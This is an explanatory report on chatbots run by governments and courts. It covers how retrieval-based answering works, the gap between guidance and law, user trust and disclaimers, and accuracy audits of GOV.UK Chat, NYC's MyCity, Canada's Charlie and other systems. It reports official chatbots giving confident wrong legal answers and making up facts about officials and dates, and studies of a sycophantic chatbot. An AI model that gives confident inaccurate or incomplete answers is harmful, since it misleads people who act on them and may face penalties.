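# Chatbots run by governments, regulators and courts: handling answers that people treat as official

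## What is an official chatbot, and what legal weight does its answer have?

An official chatbot is an assistant that a government body, regulator or court offers to the public under its own name. People ask it, in ordinary words, what they are entitled to, what they owe, which form they need and when it is due. The British government runs GOV.UK Chat inside the mobile app for GOV.UK, its main website for public services. The United States launched America.gov in September 2026, and Alaska's court system has built an assistant for people settling a dead relative's estate. Almost a dozen US federal agencies had launched or piloted simpler tools in the three years before the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on their procedures, issued its recommendations in *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022).

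### Three kinds of assistant

The oldest kind of official chatbot is scripted. Staff write the answers in advance, and the software either picks one by matching keywords in the question or leads the user through fixed questions to a fixed result. Examples are Emma, the US Citizenship and Immigration Services chatbot, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Interactive Tax Assistant. An official can read every possible answer before the public sees it, and ACUS recommended that agencies publish the full set. Prewritten answers can still mislead. The law professors Blank and Osofsky (2023), who studied both tools, criticised Emma for simplifying technical information and for answering questions too narrowly.

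Generative assistants compose a new answer for each question. They usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds passages in a set of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. GOV.UK Chat works this way. America.gov also composes its answers, using Google's AI and more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). No official reads these answers before they reach the user, so the agency has to rely on testing beforehand and automatic checks as each answer is generated.

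Agents carry out transactions as well as answering questions. Ukraine's Diia.AI produces a residency certificate when a user asks for one in the chat, and it notifies users of traffic fines with a payment link. The service was still in open beta when it reached phones, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). At launch, America.gov could explain an application but not file one, but Oberoi reports that forms, applications and renewals are due in 2027. The president has signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, according to Robles's *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (2026). With an agent, users may act on a wrong answer very soon after reading it.

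### How a RAG system answers a benefit question

A language model working alone can hallucinate, or make false statements in a confident tone. RAG reduces that risk by giving the model official text to write from. The Government Digital Service describes how GOV.UK Chat does this in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), an engineering account by the team that builds the chatbot, and *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), a technical record of the pilot version.

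Suppose a country pays a "carer's grant" to people who look after a disabled relative, and a recipient asks, "I look after my dad and I've been offered a part-time job. Can I keep my carer's grant?"

Much of the work happens before anyone asks a question. The builders first choose the documents. For GOV.UK Chat, they started with more than 700,000 pages, removed types of document likely to contain personal data or unsuitable for a chatbot, and kept about 100,000. Software then splits each page into passages. GOV.UK Chat splits pages by their headings and keeps each passage's heading with it. The pilot version held roughly 700,000 passages, about seven to a page. The page on the carer's grant might yield one passage on who can claim, another on working while claiming and another on changes the recipient must report. An embedding model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that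 passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

GOV.UK Chat first screens the carer's question. Simple pattern-matching rejects any message that contains a phone number, email address or card number. A language model then sorts the message by type, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that published guidance can answer. The model classifies the carer's question as one that guidance can answer, so it goes through.

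The system then converts the question into numbers too, and looks for the passages whose numbers are closest. This semantic search can match "part-time job" to a passage headed "Working while you claim", even though the two share no words. A passage can match closely in meaning but be out of date, so a ranking step reorders the results. Content specialists at the Government Digital Service helped set weights for every type of document on GOV.UK so that newer and more relevant material would rank higher.

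The system sends only the top-ranked passages to the language model, together with the question and an instruction to use nothing else. The model writes, "Yes. You can keep your carer's grant if you earn £150 a week or less after tax." The system then adds links to the pages the answer draws on. Finally, a language model reviews the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice, and the user sees the answer only if it passes.

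GOV.UK Chat draws exclusively on guidance. At no point in this sequence does it look up the statute.

### The layers of authority

That matters because guidance is already some distance from the law. The rules on the invented grant might look like this:

| Layer | Who produces it | Its content on work and the carer's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Nobody in "gainful employment" may receive the grant. |
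| Regulation | A minister or agency, using a power in the statute | Gainful employment means earning more than £150 a week after tax and pension contributions. A recipient must report a new job within 14 days. |
| Published guidance | The agency that pays the grant | "You can earn up to £150 a week after tax." Under a separate heading: "Tell us within 14 days if you start a job, or you may have to repay the grant." |
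| Chatbot's answer | Software working from the guidance | "You can keep your carer's grant if you earn £150 a week or less after tax." |

Statute and regulation are law. Guidance is the agency's account of the law, and the chatbot's answer restates that account. Each step leaves something out. The guidance omits pension contributions, so a carer who earns £155 after tax and pays £10 of it into a pension would conclude that she is not entitled to the grant, when in fact she is. The chatbot's answer then omits the duty to report.

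In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) describe what happens between the second row and the third as "simplexity", their term for clear, simple official explanations that neither draw attention to the law's complexity nor reduce it. The practice is older than chatbots. About ten years ago, they began examining IRS publications, form instructions and frequently asked questions, and noticed that the law in them often differed from the actual tax law, according to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*. They then studied automated tools across the federal government from 2019 to 2023, work they describe in *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025).

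Plain language is still useful, since few carers could use the regulation itself. ACUS recommended that these tools use plain wording and, wherever practicable, give users access to the underlying statutes, rules and decisions.

### Grounded, accurate and complete

People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing, and the carer's answer shows why they do not.

An answer is grounded if the source passages given to the system support it, even if those passages misstate the law. The carer's answer is grounded, because the passage on working while claiming contains the £150 limit.

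Whether an answer is accurate depends on the standard used to judge it, so the standard needs to be named. The carer's answer is accurate according to the published guidance but slightly wrong under the regulation, because of the pension contributions. The Government Digital Service checks factual accuracy against GOV.UK sources, so a high score on that measure shows agreement with the guidance but would not reveal a mistake in it.

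An answer is complete if it contains every condition, exception and threshold that could change what the user should do. The carer's answer is incomplete because it doesn't mention reporting a new job. She takes a job at £140 a week, which is under the limit, so she keeps collecting the grant and, knowing nothing about the reporting rule, doesn't tell the agency. Two months later the agency asks for the money back. The official text supported everything in the answer, and a check against the retrieved passage would have found no error, because the search hadn't returned the passage on reporting changes.

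Completeness also depends on how people read. Tax Adviser, a British magazine for tax professionals, warned that GOV.UK Chat users may act on the opening statement of an answer and ignore the conditions that follow. If an answer opens with "Yes" and mentions the 14 days in its fourth sentence, some carers will miss the deadline even though the answer is complete.

Instead of giving a doubtful answer, a system can abstain, which means declining to answer all or part of a question because it lacks sufficient support for an answer. If the carer had asked whether overtime counts towards the £150 and the search had found nothing on overtime, the system could have given the limit and said that it had found no guidance on the rest. GOV.UK Chat gives "partial" answers like this. The Government Digital Service considers a partial answer with its limits stated, or no answer at all, better than a misleading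 one.

### What the answer changes

A chatbot's answer normally changes nothing in law. The carer's entitlement and her duty to report were the same before she asked as afterwards. ACUS found that US agencies generally take the position that users cannot rely on automated guidance. In Britain, the *GOV.UK app terms and conditions*, which also cover the chatbot, do not guarantee that the information is accurate, current or complete, and they exclude the government's liability for most loss that comes from using it. The chatbot's additional terms, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), make users "responsible for checking the accuracy" of its answers. Courts can in some circumstances hold an authority to a clear assurance, but a user who acts on a chatbot's answer should not assume that they will.

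These services can nevertheless be presented to the public as sources of official answers. America.gov invites people to ask questions and "get official answers back instantly". When Associated Press reporters asked it about a third presidential term on launch day, its answer ended "I am not giving legal advice", they wrote in ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). An answer can come from an official source without committing that source to stand by it, and the word "official" does not tell users whether it does.

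In practice, the answer can matter a great deal because people act on it when they file a return, pay a fee, evict a tenant or let a deadline pass. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners wrong answers about housing and employment law that could have led them to break the law. ACUS asked agencies to consider whether people who rely on such a tool in good faith should have a defence against penalties, and to announce their position prominently.

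A general-purpose chatbot can make the same mistake about the same rule, but when a government chatbot makes it, the agency that gave the answer may also enforce the rule. Blank and Osofsky (2025), in *Automated Legal Guidance*, point out that many federal agencies have a duty to explain the law as well as to enforce it. The carer's grant agency might therefore give the incomplete answer in March and send the demand for repayment in May. The body that runs a chatbot does not always enforce the rules it explains. The Government Digital Service collects no taxes and pays no benefits, but it runs GOV.UK Chat on behalf of the Crown, and a user who sees the GOV.UK name has little reason to think about which department wrote the software.

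An official chatbot also differs from a human official in scale. A clerk who forgets to mention the 14 days misinforms one caller, and the next caller may get a better clerk. If a RAG system's search regularly misses the passage on reporting, everyone who asks the carer's question is likely to get an answer with the same omission, even if the wording varies. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat handled more than 15,000 questions from some 7,800 people in the seven weeks after its release in March 2026, before any publicity. General chatbots repeat their faults too, but an official chatbot attracts the people the rule applies to. The Government Digital Service rules out fixing specific queries one by one, because the system covers too many topics for that to work.

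People who get a tax answer from a general chatbot can check it on the tax agency's website, but those who get it from a government chatbot may think they have already consulted the official source. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some users in early tests believed the chatbot's answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. Personal detail may strengthen this impression. ACUS noted that people who type in the facts of their own case may assume that the reply has taken all of them into account, whether or not it has. The carer could have assumed this when she mentioned her father and her job offer and got a direct "Yes".

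## Do people treat these answers as authoritative, and do warnings change that?

Some users trust an official chatbot because it carries the institution's name. It is much less clear how often they act on its answers without checking them, because most studies measure people's opinions of a chatbot and few measure what they do with its answers. Warnings can teach users that the chatbot makes mistakes, but there is little evidence so far that warnings stop people from following a wrong answer.

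### Trust in the GOV.UK name

The government invited 1,000 people to the first pilot of GOV.UK Chat. Some of them underestimated or dismissed the risk of a wrong answer because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care, according to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). But answers at that stage were less accurate than the service wanted. The write-up doesn't give the number of users who discounted the risk, and the follow-up survey covered only 157 people.

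In later tests, some of the trust came from the branding. The Government Digital Service reported in November 2024 that when designers tried out different logos and styles, people took the crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. Some users believed that information from GOV.UK could not be wrong, and some thought an answer would be inaccurate only if they had asked the question badly. Some also expected to spot any mistake themselves, which is hard to justify, since people mostly ask because they don't know the rule. The carer in the earlier example had no way to notice that her answer left out the duty to report a new job.

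The designers first put a short warning on the start page and then gave it a page of its own, but neither was effective enough. They then moved it into the chat as a series of messages, timed so that users could read each one before the next appeared, and asked users to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". The messages explained hallucination and pointed out that a wrong answer can sound confident. After these changes, almost 80% of the people in the research understood that an answer might be wrong. Earlier tests had produced much lower figures, but the researchers had also changed how they asked the question, which may account for some of the rise. People who understand the risk may also still act on an answer without checking it.

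A phone screen leaves less room for warnings. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that, for the app, the designers condensed three introductory chat messages into one, without losing clarity in their view. New users also see three opening screens, the second of which reminds them that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check answers against the sources. The post gives no comprehension figure for this version to compare with the 80%. Users did say the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected from a government one, so its fluency may now be adding to the trust that the crown already brings.

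### Does it matter who gives the answer?

In some surveys, people trust government more than other sources of information. For *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), researchers in Singapore asked people to rate how much they trusted information from different fact checkers on a seven-point scale. The Singapore government averaged 5.45, news outlets 5.01 and AI systems 4.51. An official chatbot is both a government source and an AI system, so these ratings don't show how much people would trust one.

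People who trust the government don't necessarily want to use its chatbot. IDM's *AI Chatbots Must Earn Citizen Trust* describes research by the consultancy Gartner which found that only 2% of citizens choose an AI chatbot as their first channel. *When citizens meet the chatbot* (2025) reports that in survey experiments in Estonia, people's intention to use a government chatbot was associated with their trust in technology and how useful they thought the chatbot was. Both findings are about whether people choose to use a chatbot, not what they do with its answers.

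In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues showed 100 UK adults 18 short legal problems about traffic, planning and property. Lawyers had written half of the answers each person saw and ChatGPT the other half, and participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each one, from 1 to 9. Those who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. A second experiment with 78 people found the same preference by a smaller margin. Among participants who did know the source, the scores were 7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers, too close to count as a difference. So labelling the advice as ChatGPT's did not put people off it. But participants were only reporting their willingness to act, with no legal problem of their own at stake, and none of the advice carried a government's name.

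None of these studies compared what people do after getting the same wrong answer under a government name and under a private one. The evidence that an official name makes people rely more on an answer therefore comes mainly from the GOV.UK user research.

Better evidence exists on how people respond to wrong answers in general. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then got advice on five of them before answering again. Some AI assistants had a record of arguing for the right answer and others for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistants 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistants still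 persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the helpful ones. The researchers treat the two kinds of assistant as equally persuasive when people get no feedback.

Users of official chatbots usually get no such feedback, or get it too late. The carer hears nothing until the repayment demand arrives, and a taxpayer who misses a deduction may never find out. But the experiments were artificial. The first used 123 psychology students, the questions were puzzles, and the researchers told the assistants to argue for a position, which official chatbots are not built to do.

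Making users suspicious of every answer would not solve the problem either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was correct and worse when it was wrong. A useful warning would have to lower people's trust in wrong answers without making them reject correct ones.

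### Answers that seem personal

Blank and Osofsky argue that people will rely on an automated tool more than on a leaflet because the tool appears to have considered their case. *Issues with Automated Guidance* (2021), a summary of their work on the tax blog Procedurally Taxing, gives their reasoning. An IRS publication is written for all readers and lists exceptions beside the general rule, so readers can see that they have to work out where they fit. The Interactive Tax Assistant asks for personal details and then replies immediately, in personal terms and without the qualifications, so users may well conclude that it has dealt with their situation. People on low or average incomes are especially exposed because they may not be able to pay anyone to check the answer. They may also be more trusting. The tax law professor Cauble reports in *Exceptional Cases* (2025) that, in a 2021 survey,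 people on lower incomes more often said they trusted the IRS to explain what they had to do.

Cauble agrees that the IRS tool seems tailored but doubts that it is. Users pick from fixed answers to fixed questions, so the IRS can foresee every combination and the reply it will produce. She calls this "unilateral guidance in disguise", meaning a general statement that looks like an individual one. Blank and Osofsky would let users rely less on a tool that responds to their inputs than on a fixed text, partly because users' mistakes in entering information can make the tool's answer wrong. Cauble thinks the appearance of tailoring, if anything, makes their reliance "more justified not less so". Her reasoning wouldn't fully apply to generative chatbots, because an agency cannot predict what they will write.

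A generative chatbot probably gives a stronger impression of personal attention, because users can type in any facts they like. In *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the Government Digital Service promised "quick, personalised answers". The chatbot responds to the details in a question, but it has no access to anyone's records, and some people in the pilots wanted an adviser who did.

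Cauble's survey only partly supports the argument. *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (2026) analyses answers from 2,191 US adults who read about a fictional taxpayer and then saw IRS guidance from a publication, the Interactive Tax Assistant or the helpline. In one scenario, a man with breathing difficulties leaves town on his doctor's advice to escape wildfire smoke, and wonders whether he can deduct the cost. The publication rules out deducting trips for "general improvement of health", even on a doctor's advice. Users of the online tool see similar words only if they first answer "yes" when asked whether the trip was for medical care. Among people who read the publication, 77% concluded that he could not deduct the trip, compared with 53% of those who went through the tool. The law on this case is uncertain, so neither group was plainly wrong.

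The format changed people's conclusions in all four scenarios, though not always for the worse, since the tool sometimes spared them an irrelevant detail that would have misled them. But people did not expect more legal protection from the tool than from a leaflet. Cauble asked whether someone who followed overly generous guidance would escape penalties, and whether someone who followed overly strict guidance would get extra time to correct a tax return. Cauble, in *Disclaimers*, gives these results, with two scenarios for each question and between 174 and 191 people in each group:

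| Source of the guidance | Expected no penalty | Expected extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Tax Assistant | 36% and 49% | 56% and 48% |
| IRS publication | 43% and 48% | 49% and 60% |
| IRS helpline | 43% and 45% | 62% and 49% |

About half of the respondents expected extra time that the law does not give. Many people seem to expect the IRS to stand by its guidance, whatever form it comes in.

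That expectation is legally mistaken but understandable, and professionals use the same material. When Cauble asked 143 tax return preparers what they would consult to answer a client's question, 59% mentioned informal IRS guidance or the IRS website unprompted. Most said they typically use IRS publications along with other sources. A member of the public who asks a chatbot may not know what else to check.

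### Do warnings change what people do?

*AI chatbots in public services* (2023), by the behavioural research company BIT, reports the trial closest to an official chatbot. About 5,000 UK adults were asked to solve two problems using guidance on government web pages, one about a 35% rent increase and one about a constipated child. Some had only the web page, while others also had one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots filled the top of the page, and one of these opened by explaining how it worked and the limits of AI advice. Of the people given this version, 89% found the information trustworthy, compared with 90% for the version without the explanation and 92% for the web page alone. The warning also had no effect on how many people considered AI in general trustworthy.

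BIT reviewed the conversations and found no inaccurate answers, so the trial cannot show whether a warning protects people from them. Even so, people with access to a chatbot scored slightly lower on the questions than people with only the page, perhaps because the chatbot distracted them from a short, clear text. BIT later wrote that it was less worried about people distrusting AI than about people trusting the tool and thinking less.

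Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side, and showed some of them a banner above the chat throughout. The plainest banner, "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust the chatbot slightly less and rate it as less objective. But this warning did not reliably make them less convinced they were right, or more willing to apologise or make amends.

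Flattery about a quarrel with a friend may influence people in ways that a statement about a tax deadline does not. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether notices that a chatbot "may make mistakes" are just as weak. One possible explanation they give is that people can accept a general warning without feeling that it applies to them, and this seems relevant to the GOV.UK app. Users see the app's warning before they ask anything, so it is general and cannot indicate whether their own question is risky.

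Answers that sound certain can also weaken an opening warning. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models of the time systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which led people to rely too much on wrong answers. Expressing doubt in an answer can change how much people rely on it, according to the overview of research in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), although citations can raise trust even when the sources offer weak support. These findings favour putting the doubt next to the statement it concerns, as GOV.UK Chat does when it gives a partial answer and states its limits. None of these experiments tested that approach on an official chatbot.

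### What a disclaimer can do for someone who was misled

Some disclaimers are of little use even to people who read them. Each answer from the Interactive Tax Assistant comes with a disclaimer that it "does not constitute written advice in response to a specific written request" under section 6404(f) of the tax code. Cauble explains that this section automatically cancels penalties for taxpayers who relied on certain written advice from the IRS. The disclaimer therefore means that an answer from the tool does not bring this automatic relief, and it mentions no other way a user could lose money.

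The IRS does not use disclaimers consistently. Its EITC Assistant, which helps people find out whether they qualify for the earned income tax credit, comes with a plain notice that the agency does not guarantee the estimate and accepts no liability for its use. The IRS publications on medical expenses and taxable income have no disclaimer. Cauble thinks this inconsistency makes it unlikely that the IRS left disclaimers out because it doubted they work.

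Even a clear disclaimer could help users only before they act on an answer, by prompting them to get advice. Cauble discusses two examples from Blank and Osofsky. In the first, an employee uses the tool to find out whether she can deduct the cost of an MBA, wrongly concludes that she can, and enrols. The tool's answer does not entitle her to the deduction. If she claims it, she may face a penalty as well as the tax, though she might avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith. In the second, a student reports her swimming scholarship as income because of the tool's answer. If she later discovers that she didn't have to, her reliance on the tool will not give her extra time to amend her return.

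When a disclaimer is vague, some readers will assume that they can rely on the tool anyway. Others, Cauble points out, may read the disclaimer too broadly and think that penalty relief is never available. Few of her respondents mentioned the disclaimer. One thought that it had "cleared them of any responsibility", while another thought that the taxpayer deserved extra time in spite of it. A dated record of the conversation would be more useful to a taxpayer in this position, because it would show what the agency had told her. The Regulatory Review's *Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance* (2022) notes that ACUS encouraged agencies to let users obtain one.

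### Warning people about a service while inviting them to use it

Agencies have a reasonable case for warnings. Some risk of error is unavoidable with current AI, and hiding it would be worse. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), users expect accuracy warnings because these are common across the industry, and they liked being able to check answers at the source. In the app pilot, 73% of survey respondents called the service useful, though only 45 people responded. Cauble similarly defends IRS guidance on the grounds that people may reach correct conclusions more often with it than without it, but she doubts that this holds for questions that depend heavily on a person's circumstances.

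Jamie Dixon of Wirral Council objected in a comment on the designers' 2024 post that most of the effort seemed to go into explaining why the product was "not up to scratch". He asked why anyone would use a tool that could undermine credibility built up over years. A designer replied that accuracy had improved consistently since 2023 and that testing in the open would help the team find the remaining faults. The reply did not address responsibility, which concerned one of Cauble's respondents, who asked, "If they're not responsible for the advice they provide what's the point?"

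When it launched the chatbot in the app, the Government Digital Service (2026) described it as "firmly rooted in the principles of clarity, accuracy and trust". A chatbot that is usually right can deserve that description and still need a warning. The warning is harder to reconcile with the aim of saving time. The Government Digital Service reports that the chatbot saved some users a call to a department, and it wants answers to come faster still. Users who heed the warning and read the guidance themselves lose some of the time that the chatbot was supposed to save them.

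## Which official chatbots have been deployed, and how accurate were they?

Published accuracy results for official chatbots range from two correct answers out of six to almost 97%. Much of the spread comes from who did the testing and what they counted. Reporters and auditors have found serious mistakes by asking a small number of questions. Governments have mostly graded their own chatbots, in one case on more than a thousand answers, and have reported accuracy of 90% or higher for the generative ones. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) note in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, a study of Portugal's government assistant, that most studies of public-sector chatbots look at usability, satisfaction or automation, and that systematic assessments of their impact are scarce.

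### Mistakes that reporters found

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners find and follow the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its business web pages. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it with questions that an employer, shopkeeper or landlord might ask. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, the chatbot wrongly said that businesses could take a cut of their workers' tips and could refuse cash. It also said that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is legal only in rare circumstances. The Markup's follow-up, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, adds that the chatbot could not give the correct minimum wage.

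The wrong answers about tips, cash and vouchers suited the person asking, at least until an inspection. They could have harmed waiters, customers without bank cards and families with vouchers, none of whom would have seen the conversation.

After The Markup published its findings on 29 March 2024, readers began trying the chatbot. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers can withhold rent if their landlord doesn't make repairs, and posted a screenshot of the answer, which was simply "no". The reporters asked the same question twice, in the same words, and got two answers very different from his. They suspected that the city was changing the system. Whatever the reason, one reply was weak evidence of what the next user would see.

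At a panel that March, before the story came out, the city's commissioner for small business services mentioned an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds had led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said. After the story, Mayor Eric Adams kept the city's chatbot online and promised that his team would fix it. One of his advisers compared it to the mapping website MapQuest, which made mistakes in its early days and then improved.

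The city's most visible early change was to the warnings on the chatbot's page, which had said it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The new text called the chatbot a beta product, asked users to double-check its answers against the links provided, and warned them not to treat those answers as legal or professional advice. But the chatbot's own instructions don't seem to have included these warnings. When the reporters asked whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered that they could.

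The city later improved some answers and, The Markup believed, narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. Visitors eventually had to accept its limitations before using it. It stayed online for almost two years after the first report. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended.

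The Markup's articles list wrong answers but give no error rate, so they don't show how often the chatbot misled people. However, the questions were basic for anyone running a business, and the correct answers were not in doubt. A test written by the city's labour and housing staff would probably have included several of these questions.

On 20 August 2025, Malaysia's National Digital Department presented a beta version of MyGOV, an app that gives access to 34 government services. It included a chatbot running on a local language model that was still in training. *MyGOV quietly shuts down AI chatbot after it starts talking nonsense* (Wong, 2025) describes Wong's test that afternoon, in which the chatbot named the wrong ministers for three portfolios and identified the Digital Ministry's most senior civil servant as a Filipino actor and model. The department had disabled the chatbot by the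 evening, and the chat box read "coming soon".

An assistant for public services could have declined the questions about ministers. Two other mistakes mattered more because they could have misled users about when a payment or a price change took effect. Wong asked about a newly announced aid payment of 100 ringgit and a cut in petrol prices due the following month, and the chatbot wrongly replied that both had begun on 1 July 2022.

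### Canada's audit of Charlie and the phone staff

The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays many benefits, launched a chatbot called Charlie in February 2020. Nardi (2025) reports in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* that people have asked it more than 18 million questions and that the agency has spent over C$18 million on it, mostly on salaries. The journalist Escoto reports that the version the Auditor General tested was scripted.

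In October 2025 the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, reported that Charlie, the tax agency's chatbot, had accurately answered two of the six questions her staff asked it. Other AI tools open to the public accurately answered five of the six. The auditors also found that Charlie's replies tended to be brief, with little context. A member of parliament asked Hogan how a tool built for the tax agency could do worse than the average publicly available one.

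Six questions are too few to show whether Charlie was less accurate than the other tools. One more correct answer would have raised its score from 33% to 50%. The 95% confidence interval for two correct answers out of six runs from about 4% to 78%, and that assumes the questions were typical of what people ask. If Charlie and the other tools were equally accurate, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance in roughly a quarter of tests this size. The agency's own testing had at one time put Charlie's accuracy at 70%, which is within the interval and so consistent with the audit.

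The auditors tested the agency's human staff more thoroughly. Between February and May 2025 they made 167 calls to its contact centres and asked general questions that did not depend on anyone's tax records. The results appear in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*:

| Subject of the call | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
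| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

More than half of the answers human staff gave about benefits were accurate, but only a third were complete. So staff also leave out conditions, as the chatbot did in the carer's grant example. The auditors spent an average of 33 minutes in the queue and 50 minutes on the whole call. They also found that accuracy counted for less than 9% of an agent's performance score.

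The Canada Revenue Agency accepted the findings but objected to how people were using the 17%. In *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training*, published that November, it pointed out that only 50 of the 167 calls concerned individual taxes, though its opening remarks to a parliamentary committee in October had applied the 17% to all 167. General enquiries make up about a fifth of its calls, and the rest concern a particular taxpayer's account. The agency reviews more than 100,000 recorded calls a year and reported that staff had given accurate information 92% of the time.

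The point about the 50 calls is fair, but a sample of that size still puts the true rate between about 8% and 30%, which is very low. The 92% is harder to accept as an answer to the audit. Even if staff answered every account question correctly and got 56% of general questions right, the best result in the auditors' table, their overall accuracy would be about 91%. The agency's reviewers must be applying a looser standard than the auditors, or listening to a different mix of calls.

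The auditors asked Charlie only six questions, too few to show that its 33% accuracy was better than the 17% for phone staff. Other AI tools answered five of the six correctly, and chance would not easily explain so large a gap between them and the staff. These tools were therefore probably better than phone staff on general questions about individual tax, provided that the six questions were no easier than the ones the auditors asked by phone. This conclusion does not extend to benefits or business taxes, where staff did much better. Most callers also want to discuss their own account, which a general AI tool cannot access.

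### What governments found when they tested their own

The Canada Revenue Agency was already replacing its scripted chatbot, Charlie, with a generative version. The new version, still in beta, answered more than 1.5 million questions from April to August 2025, according to the agency's committee briefing, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). The agency planned to expand the chatbot's sources from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 by early November. The chatbot is available on the agency's web pages 24 hours a day, and the agency's *CRA's online chat services* describes it as the first point of contact for people who want to chat with a human agent.

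Nardi reports that tests before the November upgrade suggested an accuracy rate of "approximately 90%", citing documents that the agency gave to Parliament in December 2025. Nardi does not say how many questions were tested, who wrote them or what counted as correct. The 90% could therefore mean agreement with the agency's web pages or with tax law, and answers that omitted a condition may have been counted as correct. If the rate had applied to the 1.5 million questions from April to August, about 150,000 of the answers would have been wrong.

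The agency also told Parliament that it could not determine precisely how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but a random sample would give a good estimate. If experts checked 400 randomly chosen transcripts and found 90% of the answers correct, the true rate would probably be within about three percentage points of 90%.

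Another part of the Canadian government has done something close to this. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), which looks after the government's main website, has been testing a generative assistant called AI Answers. It covers the whole federal government, and because web pages change often, it downloads the relevant ones when someone asks a question. The office ran three public trials between June 2025 and January 2026:

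| Trial | Questions asked | Answers evaluated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | 1,763 | 800, or 13% | 94% |
| October–November 2025 | 2,866 | 994 | 95% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 3,222 | 1,155 | 96.7% |

The office's two figures for the first trial do not agree, since 13% of 1,763 is about 230. The later samples are clearer and large enough to be informative. They consist of real questions from the public, and specialists from the relevant departments helped grade the answers. Software graded 174 of the answers in the third sample by comparing them with similar ones. The office does not explain how it chose which answers to evaluate. If evaluators preferred familiar topics, for instance, the results could be too high.

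The office also counted "golden" answers, which were fully correct and useful. In the second trial, accuracy was 95% and 80.5% of the evaluated answers were golden. So roughly one answer in seven had no error serious enough to count against accuracy but still fell short in some way. Some may only have had an unhelpful link. In the third trial, the most common criticism was that a citation led to a general topic page instead of the page the user needed. Others may have lacked a condition or a deadline.

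In the trials, answers to follow-up questions were 2% more likely to contain errors than first answers, and people often add the details that decide their case in a follow-up. During the grading, the employment department also found outdated information on the government's own pages about how to submit forms, and other departments found gaps in their guidance. An automatic comparison of the answers with those pages would have missed these faults.

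Branco and colleagues made that kind of comparison in Portugal. The assistant on gov.pt, the national portal for public services, launched in January 2025. It uses RAG and covers more than 2,300 services, from passports to pensions. The researchers worked with the agency that runs it, though they aimed to show that their own smaller system, running on local computers, could match it. They wrote 146 questions, most of them with answers taken from the portal, produced a longer, chattier version of each, and typed all 292 into the assistant by hand.

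A language model graded each reply from 0 to 5 for its similarity to the expected answer. The gov.pt assistant averaged 4.02 on the short questions and 4.01 on the long ones, while the researchers' system averaged 4.14 on the short questions and 3.97 on the long ones. Without retrieval, the same model scored 3.53 on the short questions, which suggests that access to the official pages improved the answers considerably.

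A score of 4 out of 5 does not mean that 80% of the answers were right, because a reply with one wrong deadline could closely resemble the expected text and score well. The average can also be high even when some answers are useless. The researchers found that their own system scored zero on 6% of the questions it should have answered, because it wrongly treated them as outside its subject.

In testing, the gov.pt assistant declined all 61 questions that no public service should answer, including requests for a dirty joke and for a diagnosis of depression. Such requests are much easier to recognise than cases where the guidance on a pension doesn't quite cover someone's circumstances.

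### America.gov in its first days

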